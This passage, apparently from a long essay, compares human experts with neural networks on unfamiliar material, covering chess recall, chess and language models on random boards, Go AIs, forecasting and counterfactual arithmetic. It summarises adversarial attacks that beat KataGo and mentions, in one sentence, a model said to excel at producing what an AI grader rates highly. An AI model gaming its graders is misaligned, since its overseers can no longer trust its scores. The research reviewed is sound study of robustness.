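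A chunk is smaller than a position, so familiar chunks can help a player with positions they have never seen. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions from published games. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly on those four and 79% on the other five, so recognising the whole position made little difference.

Stronger chess players recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks went on to report that experts lose all their advantage on random material. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in all but one, the 1973 study, which had only three players. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about one more piece on random boards, compared with five more on real ones.

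The same pattern holds outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined studies of bridge hands, shuffled lines of computer code, musical notes and other material. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correcting for the tendency of small studies with weak results to go unpublished lowered it to 0.29.

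Chunks can explain experts' small advantage on random boards as well as their large one on real positions, because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance on a shuffled board and experts know more groups. Gobet and Simon's computer program learned chunks from real games, and its recall of random boards also improved as it learned more. On this account, experts remember less of a position when it contains fewer familiar groups, much as the shared-limits view predicts.

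However, these experiments test memory after a brief glance. A player choosing a move can keep looking at the board, and may be able to work out what to do without recognising anything.

### Playing outside a favourite opening

An opening is a standard sequence of early moves, and strong players usually specialise in a few. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) compared experts of similar overall strength who specialised in different openings. On positions from their own openings, they remembered where the pieces stood and solved problems about as well as players one standard deviation stronger.

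The effect is large for such a mild change. The positions outside the players' specialism were still ordinary chess, and an expert would have met many like them. This is a mild form of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise.

Outside their own openings, the players also considered more moves but didn't look as far ahead. Experts can therefore respond to unfamiliar positions by searching more widely, though in this study doing so did not make up for the specialised knowledge they lacked.

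### Missing a better move because of a familiar one

A familiar solution can also keep someone from finding a better one because it comes to mind first, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In the classic experiment, Abraham Luchins taught people a long method for measuring out water with jugs. Of those who had practised it, 64% then failed a problem that only a shorter method could solve, compared with 5% of those who had not.

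Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shortest. One was smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence that players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

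| Group | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate when smothered mate was possible | Found it when smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

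When the familiar solution was available, international masters did about as well as class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as class B players. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution lowered these experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 Elo points. The estimate is rough because each group had only 6 to 11 players and both groups in the lowest comparison scored zero.

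The experts knew enough to find the short mate. Candidate masters found it in two minutes on average when it was the only solution. But once they had found the smothered mate, they typically looked for only about eight more seconds before giving up. Much of the effect may therefore have come from players stopping too soon. In Firestone's terms, this was a failure of performance rather than competence.

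The grandmasters also noticed smothered mate first, but they typically found the shorter mate after about seven seconds, so greater expertise did not make people more rigid. The effect was less harmful than its size suggests, since a player who chose smothered mate would still have won the game. By contrast, networks that take shortcuts, such as those that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, get the answer wrong.

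### Networks on rearranged boards

Chess960 is a variant of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The pieces move as usual, but memorised openings are useless. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on positions from 10 million human games, with the possible moves rated by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Their largest network played at grandmaster level against people on the website Lichess without searching through future moves.

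The smallest network, the only one tested on Chess960, had a rating of 2054 in standard chess but 1539 in Chess960, playing mostly against other programs. A player rated 515 points below an opponent should score about 5%. The drop is much larger than the roughly 200 points that human specialists lost outside their openings, but Chess960 is a bigger change than an unfamiliar opening, and the specialists were solving problems rather than playing games.

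Ratings also depend on the opponents. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network, which reached ratings of 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960 against a mixture of people and programs on Lichess. But against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960.

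The researchers suggest that Stockfish plays standard chess and Chess960 the same way, by searching for the best move, while people rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. If so, Chess960 may have weakened the network's human opponents about as much as it weakened the network. This is a conjecture, since the researchers couldn't control who played against their network.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested single moves on boards kept out of the training data. Some had more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and others gave one side two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can happen in real games when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The network chose a legal move on at least 97% of these boards and on about 96% of Chess960 starting positions.

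The strangest boards had two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights (a player normally starts with two). On these boards, 90% of the network's moves were still legal. Nothing in the program prevented illegal moves, so the network must have learned something close to the rules from examples. This counts against the view that networks only memorise results.

The quality of its moves fell much more. It chose the same move as Stockfish on 56% of ordinary positions, about 30% of the boards with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, and 2% of the boards with many knights. On the boards with many knights, only 14% of its moves were among Stockfish's ten best. This is a harsh measure, because White has an overwhelming advantage on those boards and many other moves may also win.

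Puzzles are a fairer test of move quality because they usually have only one good move. The network matched Stockfish on 71% of familiar puzzles and 68% of puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces. The drop in its performance therefore depended heavily on how strange the board was and how the researchers scored its moves.

### Language models on random boards

General-purpose language models did much worse at following the rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave several models three sets of 500 positions, written as lines of text, and asked for the best move. The first set contained familiar openings, which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The second set came from playing ten random legal moves for each side. For the third, the researchers put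 the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

They measured the quality of moves by centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. Let $E_{\text{before}}$ be an engine's evaluation of the position for the player about to move, and $E_{\text{after}}$ its evaluation for the same player after the move, both in centipawns. The loss is then

$$\ell = \min\big(1000,\ \max(0,\ E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}})\big)$$

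If Stockfish puts a player 120 centipawns ahead before a move and 40 ahead after it, the move has lost 80 centipawns. A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as the engine's choice, and a loss far above 100 means it was a blunder. Pleiss and colleagues gave illegal moves the maximum loss of 1,000.

The share of illegal moves rose sharply as the boards became less familiar:

| Model and setting | Familiar openings | After random moves | Random boards |
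|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(The models wrote each move in two notations. The GPT-5 figures use the second, in which it made somewhat fewer illegal moves at minimal reasoning.)

Gemini lost an average of 14 centipawns per move on familiar openings and 729 on random boards. Illegal moves account for 516 of the 729. Its legal moves on random boards still lost about 440 centipawns each, more than the value of a knight or bishop.

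Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves on random boards partly reflects the format of the test. Pleiss and colleagues asked for a move with a short explanation and limited the length of the answer. On 40% of the random boards, Claude started writing out its reasoning and reached the limit before giving a move, which it never did on familiar openings. The researchers counted these cut-off answers as illegal moves because Claude had not followed the instructions. Without the cut-off answers, the rate was 54%.

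Like the human specialists, Claude responded differently to unfamiliar positions, but in this test doing so lowered its score. When GPT-5 was allowed to reason for longer, it used about five times as much text on random boards as on familiar openings. Its average loss fell by 65% on random boards, to 299 centipawns, and by 77% on familiar openings, to 12 centipawns.

Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised, because each additional stretch of reasoning brought a smaller percentage improvement on random boards. This is weak evidence, because reasoning reduced loss by far more centipawns on random boards than on familiar openings, where there was little loss to reduce. It also cut illegal moves on random boards from 65% to 12%, and although memorised rules could have helped with that, memorised positions are unlikely to have helped much.

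The researchers tested GPT-5 in autumn 2025 and the other two models in March 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. They also did not test Claude or Gemini with more reasoning. The rates above 50% come from these particular models answering almost immediately, so they are weak evidence of what the best models of December 2026 can do when they have time to reason.

*Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation* (2025) tested whether models detect positions that break the rules of chess. It gave them 500 such positions and told them to check each one for violations before evaluating it. Rejection rates ranged from 44% to 96% across models.

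### Why the two studies disagree about legal moves

Mészáros and colleagues' network chose legal moves on at least 90% of every kind of unfamiliar board, while GPT-5, Claude and Gemini often failed to do so at low reasoning settings. One reason is that the chess network learned only to choose moves, from more than 500 million positions, each labelled with a strong legal move. A language model learns chess from whatever its general training text contains, and has to read the board from a line of characters.

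The boards also differed in how often the player to move was in check. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must deal with the threat at once, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. The player to move was in check on 54% of Pleiss and colleagues' random boards, but on only 0.4% of their familiar openings. On Mészáros and colleagues' strangest boards, Black had only a king, so White could never be in check. Neither player is in check in a Chess960 starting position.

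Part of the rise in illegal moves therefore resembles the clinician's move to a referral hospital. The models were bad at handling check, a normal part of chess that the familiar openings hardly tested. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 22% of the random boards where it was in check and 0.9% of the others.

Check cannot be the whole explanation, though. Even when the researchers left out positions with check, every model made illegal moves more often on the random boards than on the second set. GPT-4o's rate, for instance, rose from 33% to 52%. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning also seems to have had more trouble with check on the random boards, since it made no illegal moves on the 17 positions in the second set where it was in check.

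The chess network had a milder form of the same weakness. It made only four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles, all with pinned pieces, which may not move because that would expose the king to attack. It got the other 338 positions with a pinned piece right. Testing both kinds of model on the same random boards would show how much of the remaining difference comes from training.

Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a neural network with search. It made no illegal moves, but such programs normally choose from a list of legal moves supplied by ordinary code, so this doesn't show that its network had learned the rules. Even on the kind of board where it did worst, it lost an average of only 54 centipawns per move. A neural network can therefore support strong play on strange boards when a search procedure checks its suggestions.

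### How people might do on the same boards

Nobody has given Pleiss and colleagues' random boards to human players, so their results show that the models lost accuracy, but not that people would have lost less. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for move quality. Random boards may simply be harder, and people would also have few familiar chunks to work with.

They are more confident about legality. They argue that the rules are the same on every board and anyone who knows them can check a move step by step, so unfamiliar positions should make people slower but no less accurate. This is plausible for a careful expert with enough time, but less certain for a beginner or for anyone who has to answer in a few seconds. Answering that quickly may be closer to what the models do at their lowest reasoning settings.

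The closest human evidence comes from Reingold and Sheridan, who asked 18 experts and 24 novices to find a double check, in which two pieces attack the king at once. Each trial showed six four-by-four boards, each with a king and two possible attackers. Half the trials used normal chess symbols and half used letters, which the players weren't used to.

Experts were much faster than novices with the symbols, but their advantage shrank considerably with the letters. Pleiss and colleagues report that both groups made errors on fewer than 1% of trials in both notations. The unfamiliar format slowed people down but reduced their accuracy very little, as expected from the argument about legality.

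However, the task was much easier than choosing a legal move on a full random board. Each miniature board had only three pieces, and the players had to spot an attack but didn't have to find a way out of it. The experiment also changed how the pieces looked, whereas Pleiss and colleagues changed where they stood. It somewhat supports the view that people keep to the rules in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show how often they would break them on the random boards.

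Researchers could easily run a direct test by showing the same positions to players with a range of ratings, with and without a strict time limit, on an ordinary board rather than as a line of text. The models' errors would look less distinctive if weak players under time pressure also overlooked checks in half the positions. If even beginners almost never missed them, there would be a much stronger case that people apply rules more reliably.

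### Go programs that lost to unusual play

Programs that are far better than any human player in normal games can still fail in striking ways. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them completely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program learned to make KataGo form a ring-shaped group of stones and then lose it, a method called the cyclic attack.

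More search did not remove the weakness, since KataGo could still lose when it examined as many as ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this helped only partly. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developers then added examples of that attack, and the researchers trained another attacker, which used a larger ring. It beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move.

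The repairs made the attacks less successful and may have narrowed their range. But training on one version of the attack did not protect KataGo from the next version. Similarly, training image networks on one kind of noise did not prepare them for another. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings but not the general principle that a ring can be captured like any other group.

As with adversarial images, the comparison puts the machine at a disadvantage, because nobody can search a human champion for weaknesses in this way. But people don't seem to share this particular weakness, since *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes the shapes involved as easy for a human to handle correctly.

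## Professionals outside their specialism or after conditions change

Chess players may face unfamiliar positions, but the rules stay the same. For other professionals, the conditions of the work can change too. A legislature may rewrite the tax code, a hospital may move a doctor to another department, or an industry may start to grow at twice its old rate. If experts have the same limits as neural networks, their skill should decline as their work becomes less like the cases they learned from, but they should keep much of it if they generalise better than networks do.

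### Bridge and tax law under altered rules

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg asked expert and novice bridge players to play against a computer under modified rules. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. A deeper change had whoever played the lowest card start the next round, instead of the winner of the last one. Two accounts of the results agree that deep changes gave experts more trouble than novices, but they disagree about surface changes. Bilalić and colleagues say these did more harm to the novices, while the philosopher Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, reports that they too did more harm to the experts.

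The experts still beat the novices at the modified game, so an expert was still the better choice of partner. Bilalić and colleagues also object that new rules make a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. That is a fair point about the word "expert", but a professional whose rules change still has to work under the new ones.

Tax practitioners face such changes regularly. Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991), in *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning*, ran three experiments with introductory tax students and experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. In the first, participants read a decided case and then worked on a new problem. Reading an analogous case helped both groups a little, and about equally.

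In the other two experiments, the researchers tried to increase the benefit by prompting people to think about the case in a useful way and giving them several cases. This helped the students but made the practitioners apply the cases less. The researchers traced the problem to the most experienced practitioners. The prompts and extra cases had reminded them of a well-practised rule, which interfered with applying the cases. Less experienced practitioners responded as the researchers had expected.

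Kilov describes the practitioners as less adept than novices at working with a new tax law. But the aids could have helped one group and hurt the other without making the practitioners perform worse than the novices.

Larrick and Feiler describe a similar result in medicine. Trainee doctors diagnosed skin diseases more accurately if they read a list of the visible signs before looking at a photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, although everything on it was true. Apparently, it disrupted their routine for picking out the relevant signs when examining skin.

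### Designing experiments on someone else's topic

In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) tried to separate general method from knowledge of a topic. They recruited four psychologists who studied memory, six who studied social behaviour or child development, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of psychologists had published similar numbers of journal articles, averaging 41 and 36, but the memory researchers averaged 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5.

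Participants had up to 40 minutes to investigate why people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions, a question that memory researchers had not settled. They received two theories to test:

- Shifting context: spreading out the sessions links the material to more varied circumstances, so the circumstances of the test are more likely to match some of them.
- Frequency regularity: the mind forgets material more slowly if it has come up at long intervals, because such material tends to stay useful for longer.

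Participants designed experiments on a computer by setting six variables, including the gap between study sessions and the delay before the test. The computer then produced simulated results.

| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students with higher maths scores | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke simple rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
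| Ran an experiment in which all scores were very high or all very low | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Drew correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |

(The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant.)

The psychologists' general skills carried over well outside their specialism. On ten of these skills combined, the two groups of psychologists scored equally high and far above the students. More than a third of the students judged at least one theory purely on their own opinions or experience, but none of the psychologists did.

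Testing the frequency theory properly requires delays in the same range as the gaps between study sessions. The memory researchers always chose such delays, but the other psychologists often didn't. On the three topic-specific skills combined, the other psychologists did no better than the students. All four memory researchers worked out that the shifting-context theory was wrong, but far fewer of the others did, so good method did not fully make up for missing knowledge of the topic.

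Ten psychologists are a small sample, and all had trained in the same discipline. Schunn and Anderson reply that memory researchers and social psychologists have different theories and attend different conferences. They also describe an experiment on fields further apart, in which Voss and colleagues asked political scientists, chemists and students how they would increase Soviet farm production. Political scientists who specialised in other regions spent a lot of time defining the problem first, as Soviet specialists did. The chemists approached the problem much as the students did, but they may have had the right skills without the knowledge to apply them.

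In another experiment, Schraagen asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Those from other fields worked as systematically as specialists in the senses. But specialists rated their designs much lower because, though logical, they were unlikely to work in practice.

Schunn and Anderson suggest that research on chess has made expertise look narrower than it is, because chess rewards players for recognising good positions, while scientists have to investigate things nobody has yet explained. This weakens the first premise of the shared-limits view, that skilled judgement is recognition. But it does not explain how scientists acquired their general methods, which might also come from seeing many experiments.

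### Why some training transfers

Far transfer occurs when training in one field improves performance in a quite different one. Sala and Gobet reviewed the evidence in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017). Chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises appeared to bring small gains in school subjects or general ability. The gains shrank to almost nothing in better-designed studies, where the comparison group also did something new and engaging.

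Skills can also fail to transfer between much more similar tasks. Kilov cites a study in which surgeons' years of practice and number of keyhole operations did not predict their scores on a simulator of such operations. In another, air-traffic controllers were no better than the general population at keeping track of shapes and colours. Skilled Tetris players were better than other people at mentally rotating Tetris shapes, but not at rotating letters or numbers.

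Some training does carry over to new problems. Larrick and Feiler report that brief lessons in statistics improved people's reasoning about a range of everyday decisions. Lessons in weighing costs and benefits still helped with problems from other contexts a month later. One explanation is Singley and Anderson's "identical elements" theory, which holds that a skill transfers between two tasks to the extent that both use it. Everyday decisions call for the statistical rules that the lessons taught, whereas chess and algebra have very little in common.

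This theory needs an addition to explain an experiment by Bornstein and colleagues, which *Expertise and bias* summarises. They tested medical experts for the sunk-cost error, which is persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it. The experts avoided the error in medical decisions but made it in non-medical ones, as students did. The same rule applied in both settings, so the experts probably knew it but did not recognise that it applied to the non-medical decisions. If so, applying even a general rule can depend on familiar cues.

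### Routine and adaptive experts

The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expert in *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986). Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, which is enough as long as conditions stay constant. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones. For example, a cook who knows what eggs do in a cake, and not just the recipe, can look for a substitute.

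The distinction between routine and adaptive experts helps explain why experiments on experts seem to disagree. The experienced tax practitioners behaved like routine experts when they defaulted to a practised rule. Kidney specialists in a study that Larrick and Feiler cite behaved more like adaptive experts, because they relied on basic science more than medical students did when they encountered a complex pattern of symptoms. However, the distinction explains little if researchers apply it only after seeing who copes. They can test it by first measuring how well each person understands the procedure and then changing the conditions.

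Expertise itself may make people rigid. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, called this "cognitive entrenchment", meaning that an expert's ways of organising knowledge become very stable. Larrick and Feiler conclude from his work that entrenched experts may be good at small improvements to existing ideas but find radical ones harder. Dane argued that entrenchment also depends on the working environment and on what the expert pays attention to, so experts can avoid it.

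Bilalić and colleagues review some apparent evidence that experts are rigid, but it doesn't show that they are rigid in their own work. Waitresses and bartenders, who practise not spilling drinks, were worse than people with less experience of serving drinks at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles that misleadingly suggested baseball terms, but solving such puzzles isn't something baseball fans practise. In chess, the strongest players were the least likely to miss a better move because of a familiar one.

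Attention seems to explain at least part of the problem. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which consumers read about a new allergy medicine. Those who already knew a lot about the subject learned less about the medicine's features than novices did, apparently because they assumed they had nothing to learn. When a cue told them that the information was new, they learned more than the novices. Professionals get such a cue when a new tax law is announced, but they may not get one when the patients a clinic treats change gradually.

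### Forecasts of an unpredictable world

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over roughly two decades, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did little better than chance and worse than simple formulas that extended past trends. They were about as accurate outside their specialisms as within them. Those who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything by one big idea.

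The experts also forecast badly on the subjects they knew best, so these results don't show that they lost skill outside familiar conditions. They had little forecasting skill to begin with, and Larrick and Feiler give two reasons. Political events often arise from unique conditions, so forecasters have no similar cases to learn from. The outcomes also come late and are hard to interpret.

An unpredictable world and a shifted one therefore need different explanations. Suppose a quantity has grown steadily by $g$ a year, and a forecaster assumes that it will continue to do so. It actually grows by $g'$ a year, with random variation of variance $\sigma^2$ around the new trend. The forecaster's expected squared error $h$ years ahead is

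$$\sigma^2 + (g'-g)^2 h^2$$

The first term is unpredictability, which makes forecasts too high as often as too low and remains even if the forecaster knows the new trend exactly. The second term is the shift, which pushes every forecast in the same direction. The error it causes is larger for forecasts further ahead and disappears once the forecaster learns the new trend. If forecasters missed mainly because of a shift, their errors should be mostly in one direction, and those who updated should become more accurate.

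### Forecasts of AI after a change of trend

Recent forecasts of AI progress fit the second pattern fairly well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

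Superforecasters, for example, expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Specialists also made large errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems.

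Todd also underestimated progress, although he had been more optimistic than most. In 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He attributes his errors partly to the fact that progress had sped up in 2024. He couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends.

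He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on such tests, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score of 5% used to double every year but now doubles every six months, it will reach 80% after two years instead of the 20% expected from the old trend. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts then became more accurate.

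This suggests that the forecasters faced a shift they could have learned from. But all of these forecasts depended on AI progress, so the errors are not independent. A single unusually fast period, even an unpredictable one, could have produced most of them. Company leaders may also have done well because they usually predict fast progress, and progress was fast this time. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment and GDP by now.

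Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the median for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 points too low. The shorter horizon may have helped, since a change in trend has less effect over one year than over several.

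Like the psychologists who designed experiments on someone else's topic, the superforecasters applied good general methods to a subject they knew less well, and AI experts outperformed them. In Tetlock's study, by contrast, specialist knowledge made almost no difference. A plausible explanation is that AI progress followed trends that a specialist could know about, while many political events did not.

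Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He considers it an open question how far this success extends to less usual questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best AI forecasters. That difference is far too small to show that either side is better, although the professionals had led by about 20 points a year earlier. None of these results shows how people and AI systems would compare just after a trend changes.

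### How far a model's skills travel

Engineers can test whether a language model's skills transfer by training it in one subject and measuring its performance in others. Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not improved much in other areas.

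The researchers then trained the same starting model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's performance in other fields, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other things. Both methods used mathematics, so the difference depended on how the model had learned it. Sutskever partly blamed reinforcement learning for models' narrow skills, but in this comparison it produced broader skills than imitation did.

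A skill may also fail after a small change within one subject. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis should have been able to recognize that it was missing from the list. All six models lost accuracy. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points, and the worst-affected model lost nearly 40.

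Lost familiarity may not explain the whole decline. The new version is harder for anyone who answers by elimination, because they must be confident that every named option is wrong. Physicians' scores on both versions would show how much harder it is. The dermatologists' worse performance with a list of accurate signs suggests that doctors might also lose some accuracy when the format changes. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the smaller decline for a reasoning model suggests that current models would do better.

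### Judging research proposals

Choosing research projects is a useful test of whether skill extends to new problems, because researchers have to choose before anyone knows the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Their strongest preferences produced 92 pairs in which they judged one proposal better than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

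A model that guessed on 92 pairs would typically score within about five points of 50%, so a score of 60% is only modest evidence of any skill at this task. The score is still well below the human estimate.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models could write good proposals themselves. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

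These proposals resemble the Coca-Cola studies that Schraagen's non-specialists designed, which also followed sound methods but were unlikely to work. The explanation can't be quite the same, because the models had access to far more of the relevant literature than a psychologist from another field would have read. The models may instead lack what specialists learn by running experiments and seeing them fail.

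However, both tests compare models with people's judgement, not directly with how well the proposals work. Experts who trained together may agree on a proposal that later fails. One reader of the *TASTE* post also objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A better test would be to carry out a random sample of the proposals and see whether the experts or the models predicted the results more accurately.

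### Whether models have fractionated expertise

Models' uneven skills resemble what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise in people. Differences in feedback could explain much of the unevenness. A computer can check a mathematical answer immediately, so a model can receive millions of clear corrections, but it may take months to find out whether a research proposal was any good.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, the model learned what its feedback rewarded, much as an auditor may get better at assessing accounts receivable than at detecting fraud.

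Feedback does not explain the models' errors on the reworded medical questions as easily. The models had the medical knowledge to answer the originals, and the new versions described the same patients. They lost accuracy within a single task when one answer option changed, whereas an auditor's strengths and weaknesses usually lie in different tasks. The models' errors are closer to the shortcut learning seen in image networks.

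People can show a similar weakness, like the medical experts who avoided the sunk-cost error only in medical decisions. But the change of setting was much larger for them than for the models. Researchers could measure the difference by giving doctors and current models several versions of the same cases, changing first the wording, then the answer format and finally the facts that determine the diagnosis. If both lost accuracy mainly when the facts became unfamiliar, gaps in feedback would be the better explanation for both. If only the models lost much accuracy when the wording or format changed, fractionated expertise would not explain their unevenness.

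## New puzzles and familiar tasks with changed rules

Researchers can test whether a learner works from a rule or from familiar examples by changing the rule and leaving the rest of the task alone. For example, they can ask for addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. Each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so 27 means two nines and seven ones. When 27 and 35 are added, the ones make twelve, which is one nine and three ones. That gives a 3 in the ones place and a 1 to carry. The carried 1 plus 2 and 3 makes 6, so the answer is 63. Children learn the same method at school, except that they carry at ten, so someone who ignores the change answers 62.

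If people know the method and models have learned only the usual answers, people should answer correctly in the new base and models should still answer 62. Early experiments on language models seemed to show this, though some of them had no human participants.

### Arithmetic in an unusual base

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks, each in its usual form and with altered rules. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but only 38.6% of the time in base 9. In a separate check, it gave the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, so it had not simply missed the instruction. GPT-4 judged whether chess openings were legal with 88% accuracy in normal chess. When the researchers swapped the starting places of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell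 to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-4's performance depended more on how common a base was than on how close it was to 10. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

Even so, GPT-4 had probably learned a method of addition that was partly tied to base 10, rather than just memorized sums. It got 83% of four-digit sums right in base 10, though its training data can hardly have included most of the 81 million possible pairs. With 16 worked examples in the prompt and no change to its weights, its accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9 rose to 88.4%.

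Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest that people might do worse in an unfamiliar base under time pressure and could manage with ample time. This is Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. The suggestion is plausible, though people who have carried at ten all their lives would probably make some of the same mistakes as the models.

GPT-4 is now a very old model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight openly available reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of arithmetic problems with up to ten digits. In base 10, every addition problem had at least one correct answer among the 32. For multiplication in base 7, an average of 40% of the problems had none, a larger share than in base 10. The results show that an unusual base can still cause trouble, but these models date from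 2025 and some are very small, so the best models may not have the same difficulty.

### Letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet

Letter puzzles allow a closer comparison because several studies have also given them to people. In a typical puzzle, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to work out what "i j k l" should become. Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates for *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-3 outscored the average student on most types of puzzle.

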